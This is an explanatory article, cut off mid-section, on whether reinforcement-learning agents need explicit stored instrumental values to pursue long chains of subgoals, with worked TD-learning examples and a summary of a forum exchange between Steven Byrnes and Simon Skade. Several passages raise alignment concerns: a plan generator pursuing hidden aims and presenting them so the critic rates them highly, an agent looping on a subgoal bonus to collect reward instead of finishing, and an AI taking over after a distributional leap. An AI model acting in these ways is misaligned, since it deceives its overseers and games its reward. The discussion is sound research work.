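# Whether learned value functions need stored instrumental values to pursue long chains of subgoals

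## What the question asks

Reinforcement learning is a way to train machines by trial and error, and also a way to explain how animals learn. The learner, called the agent, acts on its surroundings and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Since reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it, most such agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward still lies ahead, and act on it. Some tasks require a long series of steps, each of which matters only for what it leads to. It is an open question whether the learned value function is enough to guide an agent through such a series, or whether the agent also needs a shortcut, such as a stored estimate of how useful each intermediate goal should prove.

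A person might save money to buy a car, and buy the car to take a job in a distant town. This is a subgoal chain, a series of intermediate goals, each worth pursuing because it brings the next within reach. If an artificial agent faces the same chain but is rewarded only on the day the job starts, it gets no reward for either saving or spending its first wages, so why would it save them?

### Reward and value

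The answer needs a few definitions. A state is a situation the agent can find itself in, and a policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of every available action. The value of a state *s* under a policy π is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps to π, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; S_t = s\right]$$

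Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time *t*, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over everything that might happen while the agent follows π. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, and each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by γ again. The horizon is the number of steps between a decision and the reward it affects.

The formula applies easily to the chain. Suppose the agent has three moves to make (save, buy the car, start the job), only the last gives a reward, which is 10, and γ is 0.9. An agent that already owns the car is one move from the reward, so its state has a value of 10. The state with the money saved but no car has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the state with nothing saved has a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The agent can save or spend its first wages, and neither gives an immediate reward. Saving leads to the state with a value of 9, so saving has a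 value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Spending leaves the agent where it was, one step later, so spending has a value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The agent therefore prefers to save, even though it gets no reward until it starts the job.

This result depends on γ being between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so both options are worth 0 and the agent has no grounds for choosing. At γ = 1, the options would tie again, at 10 each, because delay would not reduce a reward's value.

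The numbers also assume that the agent goes on to finish the chain. If its policy were to gamble the savings away, having savings would be worth close to nothing. These are also the correct values, which an agent has to estimate repeatedly from experience, whereas the environment supplies rewards directly. In practice, "value function" usually means this learned estimate, which researchers also call the critic. A perfect critic would put savings at 9, but a real one may not, especially when the horizon is hundreds of decisions instead of three.

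### How a model-based agent chooses

Some agents have only a policy, also called an actor, and a critic. Others add a world model, which predicts what will happen rather than how good it would be. An agent with all three is a model-based actor-critic agent.

In its simplest form, such an agent chooses what to do by running a loop. The world model, often with the actor suggesting candidates, proposes a plan and predicts its outcome, and the critic scores that outcome. If the score is high enough, the agent acts. Otherwise, it tries another plan. The agent therefore uses the world model to determine whether a plan would work. Suppose the employer fills the vacancy and the agent learns of it. The predicted outcome of "save, buy a car, take the job" no longer includes a job, so the plan's score drops even though the critic hasn't changed.

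The further ahead the plan predicts, the less the critic has to contribute. If the plan reaches the job, the critic only has to rate the job as good. If the plan stops at "money in the bank", the critic has to give that state a single number that already accounts for everything the savings might lead to.

Dreamer, a widely used family of agents, falls between these extremes. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on controlling agile drones, uses DreamerV3 to represent the whole model-based approach. A Dreamer agent predicts during training instead of when it chooses an action. Its world model starts from a state like those the agent has met and predicts a sequence of states and rewards, called an "imagined trajectory". The actor and critic both learn from these trajectories, which are 15 steps long in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026).

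Fifteen steps will not reach a job that is a year away. Something has to account for the rest, and in Dreamer that is the critic. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, already gave it this task, and the arrangement has lasted. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the critic's estimate at the end of the trajectory as a stand-in for all later reward, however far ahead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the training target like this:

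$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat{r}_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda\,V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right)$$

The predicted reward is $\hat{r}_t$, the next imagined state is $z_{t+1}$, and *V* is the critic's current estimate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target depends on the later part of the trajectory rather than on the critic's estimate for the next state. At the last step there is no later part, so the critic's estimate replaces it entirely.

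Along a stretch with no reward, such as a long period of saving, every $\hat{r}$ is zero, so the target is a weighted average of the critic's own estimates for the imagined states, each discounted for its distance. With λ at 0.95, the default in the code printed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and a trajectory of 15 steps, a little under half of the weight (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49) falls on the final state. The earlier states therefore gain value if the critic rates the final state highly. But if the critic gives no value to any state on the trajectory, the target is zero and imagining the trajectory provides no reason to save.

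The actor learns from the same target. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, training makes an imagined action more probable when the target is higher than the critic's estimate for the state in which the agent took it, and less probable when the target is lower. The critic's predictions about the distant future thus shape the policy during training, and the actor can later pick an action without search.

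### Terminal and instrumental value

In the example, the savings are valuable only as a way to get the car, and the car only as a way to get the job. Both have instrumental value, which is the worth something has because of what it leads to. Terminal value is the worth something has for its own sake. The job has terminal value here because the reward comes with it, though for most people a job would be a means to something else.

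Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* explains the difference between the two with a trip to buy chocolate. A person pockets the car keys in order to open the car, drive to the supermarket and get the chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, the person takes the keys back out. The steps were valuable only as a means to the chocolate, so they all lose their value at once.

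The essay then describes an ideal decision-maker that assigns utility to outcomes and *expected* utility to actions. These are different types of quantity, and a careful program would not convert one into the other. The simplest version of this system has no instrumental values, since it maps each action directly onto probabilities of final outcomes. Instrumental values are added back only to save computation. If state B tends to lead to C however B was reached, a planner can look for a route to B without working out what follows each time. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction" because this regularity can fail. For example, ripping the door off a car with a steam shovel achieves the subgoal of getting in, but a car without a door is a poor way to reach the shop. In such cases the planner has to discard the precomputed value and work out the actual consequences.

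A critic does not separate instrumental from terminal value. Its estimate for a state adds immediate and later reward together, so one cannot tell from the number alone that the 9 for having savings is wholly instrumental. English similarly uses one word for both kinds of value. As Yudkowsky notes, people "want" to save a sister's life and also "want" to give her penicillin, although they would immediately drop the penicillin if they came to believe it would harm her.

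### Three meanings of "storing instrumental value"

The phrase "stored instrumental values" can refer to at least three arrangements, which behave differently enough that an argument about one may not apply to the others.

One is *implicit value*. The agent has to store the 9 for having savings somewhere. In a small problem, it can be an entry in a table with one number per state. In a modern agent, training spreads it across the weights of a neural network (the adjustable numbers inside it), and the network produces it only when given that state as input. No part of the agent labels it "the usefulness of saving" or records the reason for it. The value also changes slowly. If the employer withdraws the job, the critic will keep rating savings at 9, and the agent will keep saving, until further training lowers the figure. The agent can stop sooner if the state includes the news in a form the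 critic has learned to respond to, or if the world model predicts far enough ahead for the missing job to show up in the plan.

A *stored instrumental estimate* is an explicit figure that the agent keeps in memory with a subgoal, such as "save for a car: expected usefulness 9". The agent reads off the figure whenever the subgoal comes up, without thinking through the car and the job again. A writer using the name Towards_Keeperhood proposed this shortcut in an online exchange with Steven Byrnes, a researcher who models the brain as an actor-critic agent. The world model presumably produces the figure by working back from the final goal. The agent also needs a critic that responds to the figure, because a number in memory does not motivate anything by itself. If the job disappears, the agent can correct the figure in a single step, without retraining. But an agent that never recomputes the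 figure will save for a car it has no use for, which is the leak that Yudkowsky's steam shovel illustrates.

The remaining possibility is *subgoal reward*, where the designer pays the agent for reaching the intermediate goal. Unlike the other two arrangements, this changes the sum that training maximises. Suppose the agent in the example earns a bonus of 2 every time it completes its savings. Finishing the chain from the start is now worth 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1. Saving up, wasting the money on the next move and saving up again, for ever, is worth 2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 10.5, and an agent that does this never takes the job. Training now treats having savings as good for its own sake, so withdrawing the job would make no difference to this agent.

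Whether learned value functions need stored instrumental values depends on which kind of stored value is meant. If implicit value counts, the answer is mostly yes. An agent whose critic rates savings no higher than an empty account has no reason to save, unless its predictions extend all the way to the job. It is uncertain whether training can make these implicit values accurate when the reward is hundreds of steps away. Rewarding subgoals is a choice about what to train for, and it may make a chain easier to learn but risks teaching something else.

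The disagreement is over whether an agent needs a stored estimate of instrumental value. It can work without one on a short chain, as in the three-move example. The claim to test is that beyond some length, or for goals unlike any the agent has reached before, implicit value and prediction together are not enough, and the agent will keep working on a step whose payoff it is no longer considering only if it has stored an explicit value for that step.

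## The argument for stored estimates and the reply to it

The case for storing instrumental value comes from a long exchange of comments between Byrnes and Towards_Keeperhood, whose profile on the forum LessWrong gives his name as Simon Skade. They wrote under Byrnes's *steve2152's Shortform* (2019), a page of short notes on the AI Alignment Forum that also appears on LessWrong as *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*. The forum shows a comment's age instead of its date, and in early September 2025 it listed the opening comments as five months old, so the exchange began in about March or April 2025.

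Byrnes and Skade came to the question of subgoals through a note Byrnes had written about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. He divided the problem into "outer alignment", which means that the reward agrees with what the designers want, and "inner alignment", which means that the learned value function's rating of a plan agrees with the reward the plan would eventually bring. Skade replied that an agent could meet both conditions and still be dangerous, because most of its ability would lie in the part that generates plans, and that part might come to pursue aims of its own and present them so that the value function rated them highly. Byrnes thought it unlikely that a world model would come to contain a complete hidden planner. He worried instead that the agent would work exactly as designed and produce a terrible plan.

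Over several rounds, Skade narrowed his claim. He argued that in a very capable agent, explicit calculation in the world model would determine what the agent achieved, and the value function would mostly pass the results along. He proposed stored estimates as the mechanism for this. Both men were discussing model-based actor-critic agents. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says that large language models are not part of the threat he works on.

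### Valence as a sum over concepts

In Byrnes's model of the brain, a "thought generator", which includes the world model, settles on a thought. The value function then estimates the thought's valence, meaning how motivating or demotivating it is. The brainstem either uses this estimate or overrides it based on more direct information, such as the pain of a stubbed toe. A plan is one kind of thought. If its valence is positive, the person acts on it. Otherwise, another thought replaces it.

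A thought is made up of concepts, some more strongly active than others. Byrnes compares the value function to a big table that holds a number for each concept and adds the numbers up. In symbols:

$$V(\text{thought}) \approx \sum_i w_i\, a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is how strongly concept *i* is active in the thought, and $w_i$ is the weight that past reward has given it. Byrnes describes the sum as only roughly linear. His example is a tired person who thinks of getting up to eat some candy. "Eating candy" has a positive weight and "standing up" a negative one. If, for illustration, the weights are 10 and −4 and both concepts are fully active, the valence is 6 and the person gets up.

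Weights can attach to anything the world model represents. In an earlier post, *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes assigns values even to concepts as abstract as "differentiate both sides of the equation". He assumes the weights come from something like temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves a value estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state.

Skade had expected Byrnes to defend a much more sophisticated value function, one that captures well which thoughts are useful. Byrnes said his view was closer to the simple version that Skade had described as Skade's own. They therefore agreed that the value function is simple but disagreed about how much an agent can do with it.

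Skade doubted that the value function could do much with abstract plans. An agent will have tried few of them, so it has little experience from which to learn their values, while the world model's predictions extend further. Byrnes answered with the example of a plan to pick the lock on a cabinet and eat the candy inside. The world model predicts whether the plan will work, and nobody can simply decide to believe that it will. The concept "me eating candy" is strongly active if success looks nearly certain and immediate, but only weakly active if the lock looks too hard or would take six hours. The value function does the same sum as before. Suppose picking the lock also costs 4. A candy concept at full strength gives 10 − 4 = 6, while one at 0.3 gives 3 − 4 = −1, and the person thinks of something else.

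This persuaded Skade on one point. He had been treating the value function as a way to assess whether plans would work, and he called those parts of his comments confused. He now agreed that the predicted outcome comes with the plan and that the value function rates that outcome.

The result is close to an expected-value calculation because likelier outcomes count for more, though the agent never computes an expected value. But the outcome has to be part of the thought. Byrnes insisted that he would not go to such trouble without the idea of eating candy at the end. He also accepted that a distant or abstract outcome motivates less, even when it is not especially unlikely.

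### The case for a stored estimate

Skade's objection starts from the need to have the outcome in mind. Suppose an agent takes on a very difficult goal. The chain of subgoals may be so long that the agent can't think about all of it while working on one subgoal. The outcome then drops out of the thought, and the sum loses its large positive term. The subgoals can't replace that term, because the agent has never achieved anything similar and so past reward has given them no weight of their own. The thought is now mostly about effort, so the agent ought to stop.

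Skade's own experience suggested that people don't stop working toward a goal when they aren't imagining it. He believed he worked mainly for a future in which happy people with interesting lives fill the galaxies, but he did not usually imagine that future as he worked, so the valence had to come from something else.

He proposed stored instrumental estimates to supply it. A thought would then have the form "do this to make progress on that subgoal, which has expected utility X", and the value function would output a valence roughly proportional to X. In the sum, X is one more input with a positive weight, and it takes the place of the missing outcome.

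The world model would produce the figures by starting with the value that the value function gives to the end goal and working backwards. It would give each subgoal a figure based on how likely it is to lead to the larger goal and with what resources. Leaving aside resources and alternative routes, a subgoal with a 50% chance of leading to an end goal worth 100 gets 50, and an earlier subgoal with a 40% chance of leading to that one gets 20.

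Skade added that the thought of saving 1,000 lives does not have 1,000 times the valence of the thought of saving one. The linear model fits this observation if there is a limit to how active the concept "saving lives" can be, however large the number. A world model that can multiply has no such limit, so its estimates will diverge from the value function's. Skade argued that in very smart and reflective people, the explicit estimates do more to determine which difficult goals they achieve. He thought an artificial agent with a simple value function might need to work the same way to become extremely capable, but he wasn't sure.

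An agent could store estimates for all its subgoals and still be just as insensitive to scale, so the claim about scale does not follow from the proposal about storage. Skade's figures start from the value that the value function gives the end goal. If that value is too low for 1,000 lives, every figure derived from it will be too low by the same factor. To correct the error, the world model would need its own rule, such as counting every life equally, and the agent would need a motive to follow that rule when it conflicted with the agent's valence.

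### Compression and approval

Byrnes replied that nobody needs to keep the whole chain in mind, because one concept can stand for a group of others. A person can think "I'm following the instructions" without thinking about each step.

This answer deals with the length of the chain better than with its novelty. "Following the instructions" motivates someone because doing so has led to reward before, or because it brings the finished product to mind. A new concept that stands for fifty unfamiliar steps has no record of reward, so it will have positive valence only if it includes something that already does. Often it will include such a thing. A label like "my plan for getting the candy" easily brings the candy back into the thought, and the agent then needs no stored estimate.

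Habit can also shorten the chain. In an older discussion, Byrnes gave two reasons why someone might put on their shoes to go to a candy store. At first, they picture themselves eating candy ten minutes later. After many trips, the brain has cached the idea that good things follow, and they put on the shoes without picturing any candy. Byrnes thought the brain combines the two, so a person can plan as far as a state with a high cached value, even if that state brings no reward itself. This implicit value helps with a new goal to the extent that its steps are familiar, but Skade's argument was about subgoals with no learned value.

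Byrnes attributed people's pursuit of long-term goals mainly to approval. He argued that someone saving for a car usually benefits immediately, because they are proud to tell their friends about it, rather than sacrificing now for a later benefit. Once they associate saving with that pride, saving feels good even when they aren't thinking about their friends. He suspected that Skade's motives for a day's work were mainly social too.

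As evidence, Byrnes pointed to people's suspicion of long-term plans whose first step earns no approval. He expected most people to assume that someone who says they took a high-paying job to give the money to charity ("earning to give") is either lying or a psychopath. But he thought that someone whose role models admire work towards good long-term outcomes can sincerely want those outcomes while also getting approval for the work.

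Skade agreed that people, including him, probably find the motivation for long-term objectives this way, and that human value functions probably don't defer to the world model's estimates. This was a large concession, since his own working life had been his main evidence that something like a stored estimate must exist. Byrnes relied on everyday observation and cited no experiments.

However, approval solves the problem by changing the task. If each step earns approval, then saving is itself rewarded, and the steps no longer matter only for what they lead to. This resembles subgoal reward, except that the reward comes from the person's social instincts instead of a designer. An artificial agent without those instincts, rewarded only at the end, would still face the difficulty Skade described.

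### Whether TD learning could teach an agent to follow the figure

Skade suggested that the value function might learn to respond to a stored estimate because this would let the agent complete difficult, long-range tasks that yield reward. Byrnes found this unrealistic because TD learning is a simple update rule with no foresight, so a habit's future usefulness can't cause the agent to learn it now.

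He was right about the rule, but Skade's idea doesn't depend on foresight. Skade had earlier described a more gradual route, in which each change needs only past success. An agent asks itself "what are my goals here?", and the answer often leads to a plan with a higher valence, so asking the question becomes motivating. Later, the agent tries carefully predicting whether a plan will achieve its stated goals, and finds mistakes that the value function had missed. Whenever the world model's prediction turns out to be better than the value function's guess, training moves the guess towards the prediction.

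Neither of them put numbers on this, but the linear model makes it fairly easy to check. After each step, TD learning computes an error, δ, and uses it to change every weight:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now}), \qquad \Delta w_i = \alpha\,\delta\,a_i$$

The reward is *r*, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the figure X is one of the inputs, with its own weight $w_X$. If thoughts with a high X tend to turn out better than the rest of the sum predicted, δ is positive on those occasions and $w_X$ rises. The agent could learn this weight on short tasks, where reward arrives soon enough to test the figures, and then apply it to a goal it has never pursued. The best argument for Skade's proposal is that "high expected utility" has a record of reward even when the subgoal is too new to have one.

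Byrnes accepted something close to this. He agreed that a person's world model could contain the concept "I will have high expected utility", that the concept could acquire a high valence, and that the person would then act on explicit beliefs about utility, at least while thinking about them. But he denied that "utility" could mean just anything. Suppose he declared his utility to be the fraction of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons. Shirt buttons have no connection to anything that has rewarded him, so increasing this "utility" would seem pointless and he wouldn't do it.

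The outcome is less clear when a figure has tracked reward through hundreds of short tasks and then stops tracking it on a new kind of task. The figure's weight is still high, so the agent follows it anyway. Skade raised a version of this problem early on. He suggested that a self-model the value function had learned to rely on could act without constraint in circumstances unlike training. Byrnes himself expects a learned value function to predict reward fairly well in familiar circumstances but probably not in unfamiliar ones.

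His answer was that learning never stops. When the value function predicts a reward and the reward doesn't arrive, TD learning changes the prediction. He gave the example of a woman who has always liked jazz but is now clinically depressed. She puts some on, doesn't enjoy it, and turns it off. She has also learned not to put it on in that mood.

How well this correction works for a stored figure depends on how the agent maintains the figure. Suppose the agent reads a fixed 9 for its current subgoal, $w_X$ is 1, nothing else contributes to the sum, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.01. A step passes with no reward and the subgoal still unfinished. The first thought had a value of 9 and the next has a discounted value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the error is −0.9 and the weight falls to about 0.92. After ten such steps, the weight is about 0.43. The agent has lost more than half its motivation, even though the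 plan may be going well.

The problem arises because the agent's estimate stayed fixed, whereas correct values rise as reward gets closer. That is why the savings in the earlier example were worth 9 and the car 10. If the agent raises its estimate from 9 to 10 as it advances, the next thought contributes 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the error is zero and the weight doesn't change. An agent that stores estimates therefore has to revise them for progress and delay, or TD learning will train it to ignore them.

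Revising the stored estimates creates a different risk. Training compares each estimate with the next, so as long as the estimate rises on schedule, the error stays at zero whether or not the goal is achievable. The agent finds out only when the reward is due. If it expected 10 and got nothing, the error is −10, which with these numbers lowers $w_X$ from 1 to 0. Every goal uses the same weight, so one failure would stop the agent from responding to any of its stored estimates. The effect would be smaller if the learning rate were lower or if other active concepts shared the error.

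The woman in Byrnes's example finds out about the jazz within minutes. An agent working on a project that produces its result in ten years could rely on a mistaken estimate for most of that time, unless something exposes the mistake earlier. The agent might notice a missed milestone and lower the estimate itself, or a person might see their friends lose interest. So TD learning can teach an agent to defer to explicit estimates, but its evidence about whether to trust them comes from completed tasks, and the estimates are supposed to be most useful on tasks that take a very long time to complete.

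### Whether choosing between plans depends on the value function

After conceding the point about human motivation, Skade distinguished why he felt motivated to work at all from why he chose one project over another. He accepted that the reasons for his motivation might be social. But he would choose between projects by estimating how much each would reduce the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. He argued that this choice did not depend on the value function, and that such choices are the ones that add up to long-range achievements.

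Byrnes replied that the comparison uses both parts of the mind. The world model predicts that plan A reduces the probability more, and the value function rates a lower probability as good.

Suppose plan A lowers the probability by three percentage points and plan B by one, and they are otherwise alike. Any positive weight on lower risk puts plan A ahead, whether the weight is 1 or 1,000. Skade is right that the ranking comes from the world model's estimates and that the value function's finer judgements don't affect it. But a negative weight would reverse the ranking, and a weight of zero would give the agent no reason to prefer either plan, so Byrnes is right that the choice depends on the value function. If the plans also differ in effort or money, the size of the weight matters too.

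Skade then said he had been imagining a value function that doesn't rate the probability of catastrophe at all. In his picture, the valence comes from thoughts such as "I am thinking like the person I want to be", which are equally attractive whichever plan wins. The value function would then keep the reasoning going without affecting its conclusion.

Skade's extreme case was a "keeper", a character from the fictional world of dath ilan who has trained himself to estimate expected utilities for his next action or thought, and does so all the time. Skade didn't think the ordinary account of a model-based agent described such a person well. Byrnes thought it did. If the keeper uses a heuristic, he must find it motivating, and he does so because of his past rewards.

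Skade suggested that the keeper's training might have rewarded productive thinking in general, so that he would keep enjoying it whatever goal he applied it to. Byrnes answered with the jazz example, arguing that productive thinking would stop being motivating if it stopped leading to reward. Skade agreed that this made his hypothesis unrealistic.

Byrnes acknowledged that a trainee who admired his teacher might go on believing in whatever goals, virtues or ways of thinking the teacher had called good. The reward would come from imagining that he impresses people he looks up to. Byrnes added that social reward can support many different motivations, since cultural norms are somewhat arbitrary.

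This partly supports Skade's position. If approval can attach to the rule "do whatever has the highest expected utility", explicit estimates can lead people to goals they have never been rewarded for pursuing. On Byrnes's account, the motivation would still depend on real or imagined approval continuing to feel rewarding. Skade thought it plausible that imagined admiration is a reward in itself, but he was unsure, and he couldn't see why a brain would work that way instead of rewarding only actual admiration and learning to predict it.

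Byrnes and Skade did not settle whether very hard problems require explicit estimates. Byrnes considered opening the locked cabinet an example of good long-term planning without them. Skade thought the task was too easy and involved too few steps to count, and that the value function is too inconsistent to manage something much harder. Neither had a suitable test case, because opening a cabinet shows little about a chain of several hundred steps and the keeper is fictional.

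Skade's proposal still included a learned value function. So did the design he described in a separate comment about attention, where he wrote that the obvious way to design a mind is to have it focus wherever it can gain the most expected utility for the resources required.

### Skade's later sequence

Skade returned to model-based agents in *Advanced Intro to AI Alignment*, a sequence of posts. Parts 0, 1 and 2 appeared on the Alignment Forum around the start of 2026. An audio version of part 2, *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026), is dated 2 January.

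In the exchange, Skade had resisted the idea that inner alignment is about getting the value function to predict reward accurately, because he thought the world model's estimates mattered more. In part 2, however, he describes a critic trained to predict reward and places the centre of the alignment problem there. The critic should assign high value to outcomes people like and low value to outcomes they don't. He introduces this problem without appealing to stored estimates for subgoals.

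One of Skade's concerns from the exchange carries over to Part 2, which opens its list of difficulties with the "distributional leap", the move from the situations an AI trains in to situations where it could take over. Skade had argued that many different sets of values can fit the same rewards during training and then disagree about anything new. His argument about long chains also still applies when the focus shifts to the critic, since a critic that rates final outcomes correctly might still give the agent no reason to take the first of several hundred steps.

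## How value moves back along a chain

TD learning is the usual way to carry value from the end of a chain back to its start. In its simplest form, the critic is a table with one number per state, and after each step the agent changes one entry:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here *s* is the state the agent just left, *s′* is the state it entered, and *r* is the reward it received on the way. The bracketed term is the same TD error as before, which is the target, r + γV(s′), minus the old estimate. The step size α is the fraction of that error the update removes, so the entry moves a tenth of the way to the target at α = 0.1 and all the way at α = 1. The state that ends the task always has a value of 0, since no reward follows it.

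This is called bootstrapping because the target contains an estimate. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes it as learning "a guess from a guess". It gives the example of a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home, gets stuck in traffic, and after 25 minutes expects to need another 25. TD learning moves the original estimate towards 50 minutes straight away, whereas a method based on the actual outcome can't update it until the driver is home. An agent on a long chain can likewise learn before it finishes, but each update can only pass back value that the next state already has.

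### A corridor of ten steps

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of ten states and leaves by the far end. Each episode is one complete walk of ten transitions, and only the last transition brings a reward of 1. Every entry in the table starts at 0, γ is 0.99, and the agent updates each state's entry as it leaves that state.

With α = 1, the first nine updates of the first walk change nothing, because each state and the one after it both have a value of zero. The tenth update gives the tenth state a value of 1. On the second walk the ninth state gets 0.99, and on the third the eighth gets 0.98. The value moves back one state per walk, so the first state gets its value of 0.99⁹, about 0.91, on the tenth walk.

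With α = 0.1, the first state's value is about 9 × 10⁻¹¹ by then (0.1¹⁰ × 0.99⁹), because each of the ten updates passed back only a tenth of the value.

| Walks completed (α = 0.1) | First state | Sixth state | Tenth state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.002 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Correct value | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

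The first state gets a little over half its correct value after about 100 walks, which is the number of states divided by α. A corridor of 300 states would need about 3,000 walks, so the number of walks grows roughly in proportion to the length. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) state in *RUDDER* that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay, but that isn't true of this corridor. The amount of value that has reached the first state after the first few walks does shrink exponentially with length.

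An agent can act on even a tiny value if it rates every alternative at exactly 0, because 9 × 10⁻¹¹ is then the highest value available. Sutton and Barto tested an agent in a maze of 47 states with a reward only at the goal and α at 0.1. The agent took about 25 episodes to find a near-optimal route, and it learned one more step of the route in each early episode. But a distraction worth 0.01 would outrank the first state of the corridor until about the 45th walk, and an agent that keeps choosing the distraction may never complete 45 walks.

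### What the trained critic contains

Sutton and Barto report proofs that, for a fixed policy, TD learning's value estimates converge to the correct values. The estimates converge on average if the step size α is small and constant, and with probability 1 if α shrinks on a suitable schedule. Most of these proofs apply only when the values are stored in a table, but some extend to linear critics, which include the weighted sum Byrnes describes.

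In the corridor, the values in the converged table rise from 0.91 for the first state to 0.99 for the ninth and 1 for the tenth. Leaving any of the first nine states brings no reward, so their values are entirely instrumental. A converged value function therefore already stores instrumental values, although they aren't labelled as instrumental.

TD learning with γ close to 1 would arrive at much the same values as Skade's proposed estimates, about 50 and 20 for the two subgoals in the earlier example, by averaging over many attempts. But Skade's agent calculates them before it has made any attempts. So a separate store is only useful where the critic has too little experience or its values change too slowly.

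Learned values can change very slowly. Suppose the reward disappears after training. With α = 1, the first state keeps its value of 0.91 for nine more walks and drops to 0 on the tenth. With α = 0.1, its value is still 0.41 after a hundred unrewarded walks.

### Passing value back several steps at once

One way to speed this up is to look at more than one reward before bootstrapping. An *n*-step return adds up the next *n* rewards and uses the critic only for what comes after them:

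$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n V(s_n)$$

With *n* = 3 and α = 1, value moves back three states per walk, and the first state of the corridor gets its value on the fourth walk instead of the tenth. If *n* covers the rest of the episode, the target contains no estimate. This is the Monte Carlo method.

Longer returns also depend less on the critic's accuracy. Sutton and Barto show that the largest error in the average *n*-step target is at most γⁿ times the largest error in the current estimates. At γ = 0.99, this bound is 99% of the largest current error for one step and about 90% for ten.

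However, a longer return includes more chance events, such as wrong turns or lucky breaks, so the agent needs more attempts to average them out. This problem doesn't arise in the corridor because every walk there is identical. When Sutton and Barto compared values of *n* on a random walk through 19 states, intermediate values gave the most accurate estimates over the first ten episodes.

Eligibility traces spread the credit without making the agent wait *n* steps. Each visit to a state leaves a trace, which fades by a factor of γλ per step. When a TD error occurs, the agent updates every state's value in proportion to its remaining trace. As in Dreamer's training target, setting λ to 0 gives the one-step rule and setting it to 1 gives the Monte Carlo method.

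With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, the first state of the corridor has a value of 0.09 after one walk and about 0.59 after ten. With λ = 0.9, its value after one walk is about 0.035. A trace at λ = 0.9 falls below 1% of its original strength after 40 steps and to around 10⁻¹⁵ after 300. On a chain of several hundred steps, the agent must either bootstrap over many episodes or set λ very close to 1 and accept noisier updates.

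*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes eligibility traces as historically important. For years researchers generally believed they didn't work with neural networks, but they are now returning. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify one reason they have been difficult to use. Popular training methods such as Adam give each weight its own step size and keep changing it. If the agent applies the current step size to a trace from an earlier state, the total update no longer matches the multi-step target it is supposed to reproduce. Elelimy and White solve this by building the step size into the trace when the agent visits the state. Adam's step sizes depend on errors that haven't happened yet at that point, so Elelimy and White designed a replacement.

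On simulated robot control, their algorithms matched earlier ones that learn without stored experience, and in most environments they did as well as or better than PPO, a standard method that stores batches of experience. They also beat the earlier algorithms on every miniature Atari game tested. These results show that traces can work in modern networks, but they are weaker evidence about long chains because neither set of tasks isolates hundreds of unrewarded steps.

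Arjona-Medina and colleagues moved the reward instead of the value. They trained a network on completed episodes to predict an episode's total reward from its full sequence of states and actions, then gave each step reward according to how much it changed the prediction. If an agent needs a key to open a treasure room, picking up the key raises the prediction, so the agent gets most of the reward at that moment. The total reward for an episode and the best policy stay the same, unlike with the savings bonus, where the agent could earn more reward by never taking the job. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, they reported exponentially faster learning than with eligibility traces. The network still needs completed episodes to learn from, including some that earned the reward.

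### Learning more than once from the same experience

An agent can also reuse past experience. Many deep reinforcement learning agents store transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The corridor never changes, so replaying one recorded walk a hundred times has the same effect on the table as walking it a hundred times.

The order of replay also matters. With α = 1, replaying one walk backwards fills in the whole table in a single pass, because each state's successor already has its value. With α = 0.1, the benefit is small because most of the delay comes from the small step size. The first state reaches 0.50 after 91 backward passes, compared with 100 forward ones.

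Random sampling loses much of this advantage. Elelimy and White point out that it destroys the order of events over longer periods, and that the agent can't learn from a transition until it is sampled from the buffer. Agents with a buffer often use *n*-step returns to compensate, but *n* is typically only 3 or 5.

A world model lets the agent train on steps in an order it has never taken them. In Sutton and Barto's maze, an agent called Dyna-Q recorded where each action had led. After every real step, it picked some recorded actions at random, looked up their results and applied the TD rule to them. Without these imagined updates, the agent needed about 25 episodes to find a near-optimal route. With five per real step it needed about five episodes, and with fifty it needed three.

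Many of those imagined updates were useless, because they went from one zero-valued state to another. Prioritized sweeping avoids this by working backwards from a state whose value has just changed, updating the states that lead to it, then the states that lead to those. Sutton and Barto say this often finds the best solution to maze tasks five to ten times faster. Dreamer's imagined trajectories run forwards instead.

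### Predicting visits instead of reward

A critic combines two things in one number: where the agent is likely to go and how much reward it will find there. The successor representation keeps them apart. For each state, it stores how often the agent can expect to visit every other state, with later visits discounted. The agent then multiplies each expected visit by the reward at that state and adds up the results. The article *successor representations explained* writes this for the value of an action:

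$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s^*} \mu(s^* \mid s,a)\; r(s^*)$$

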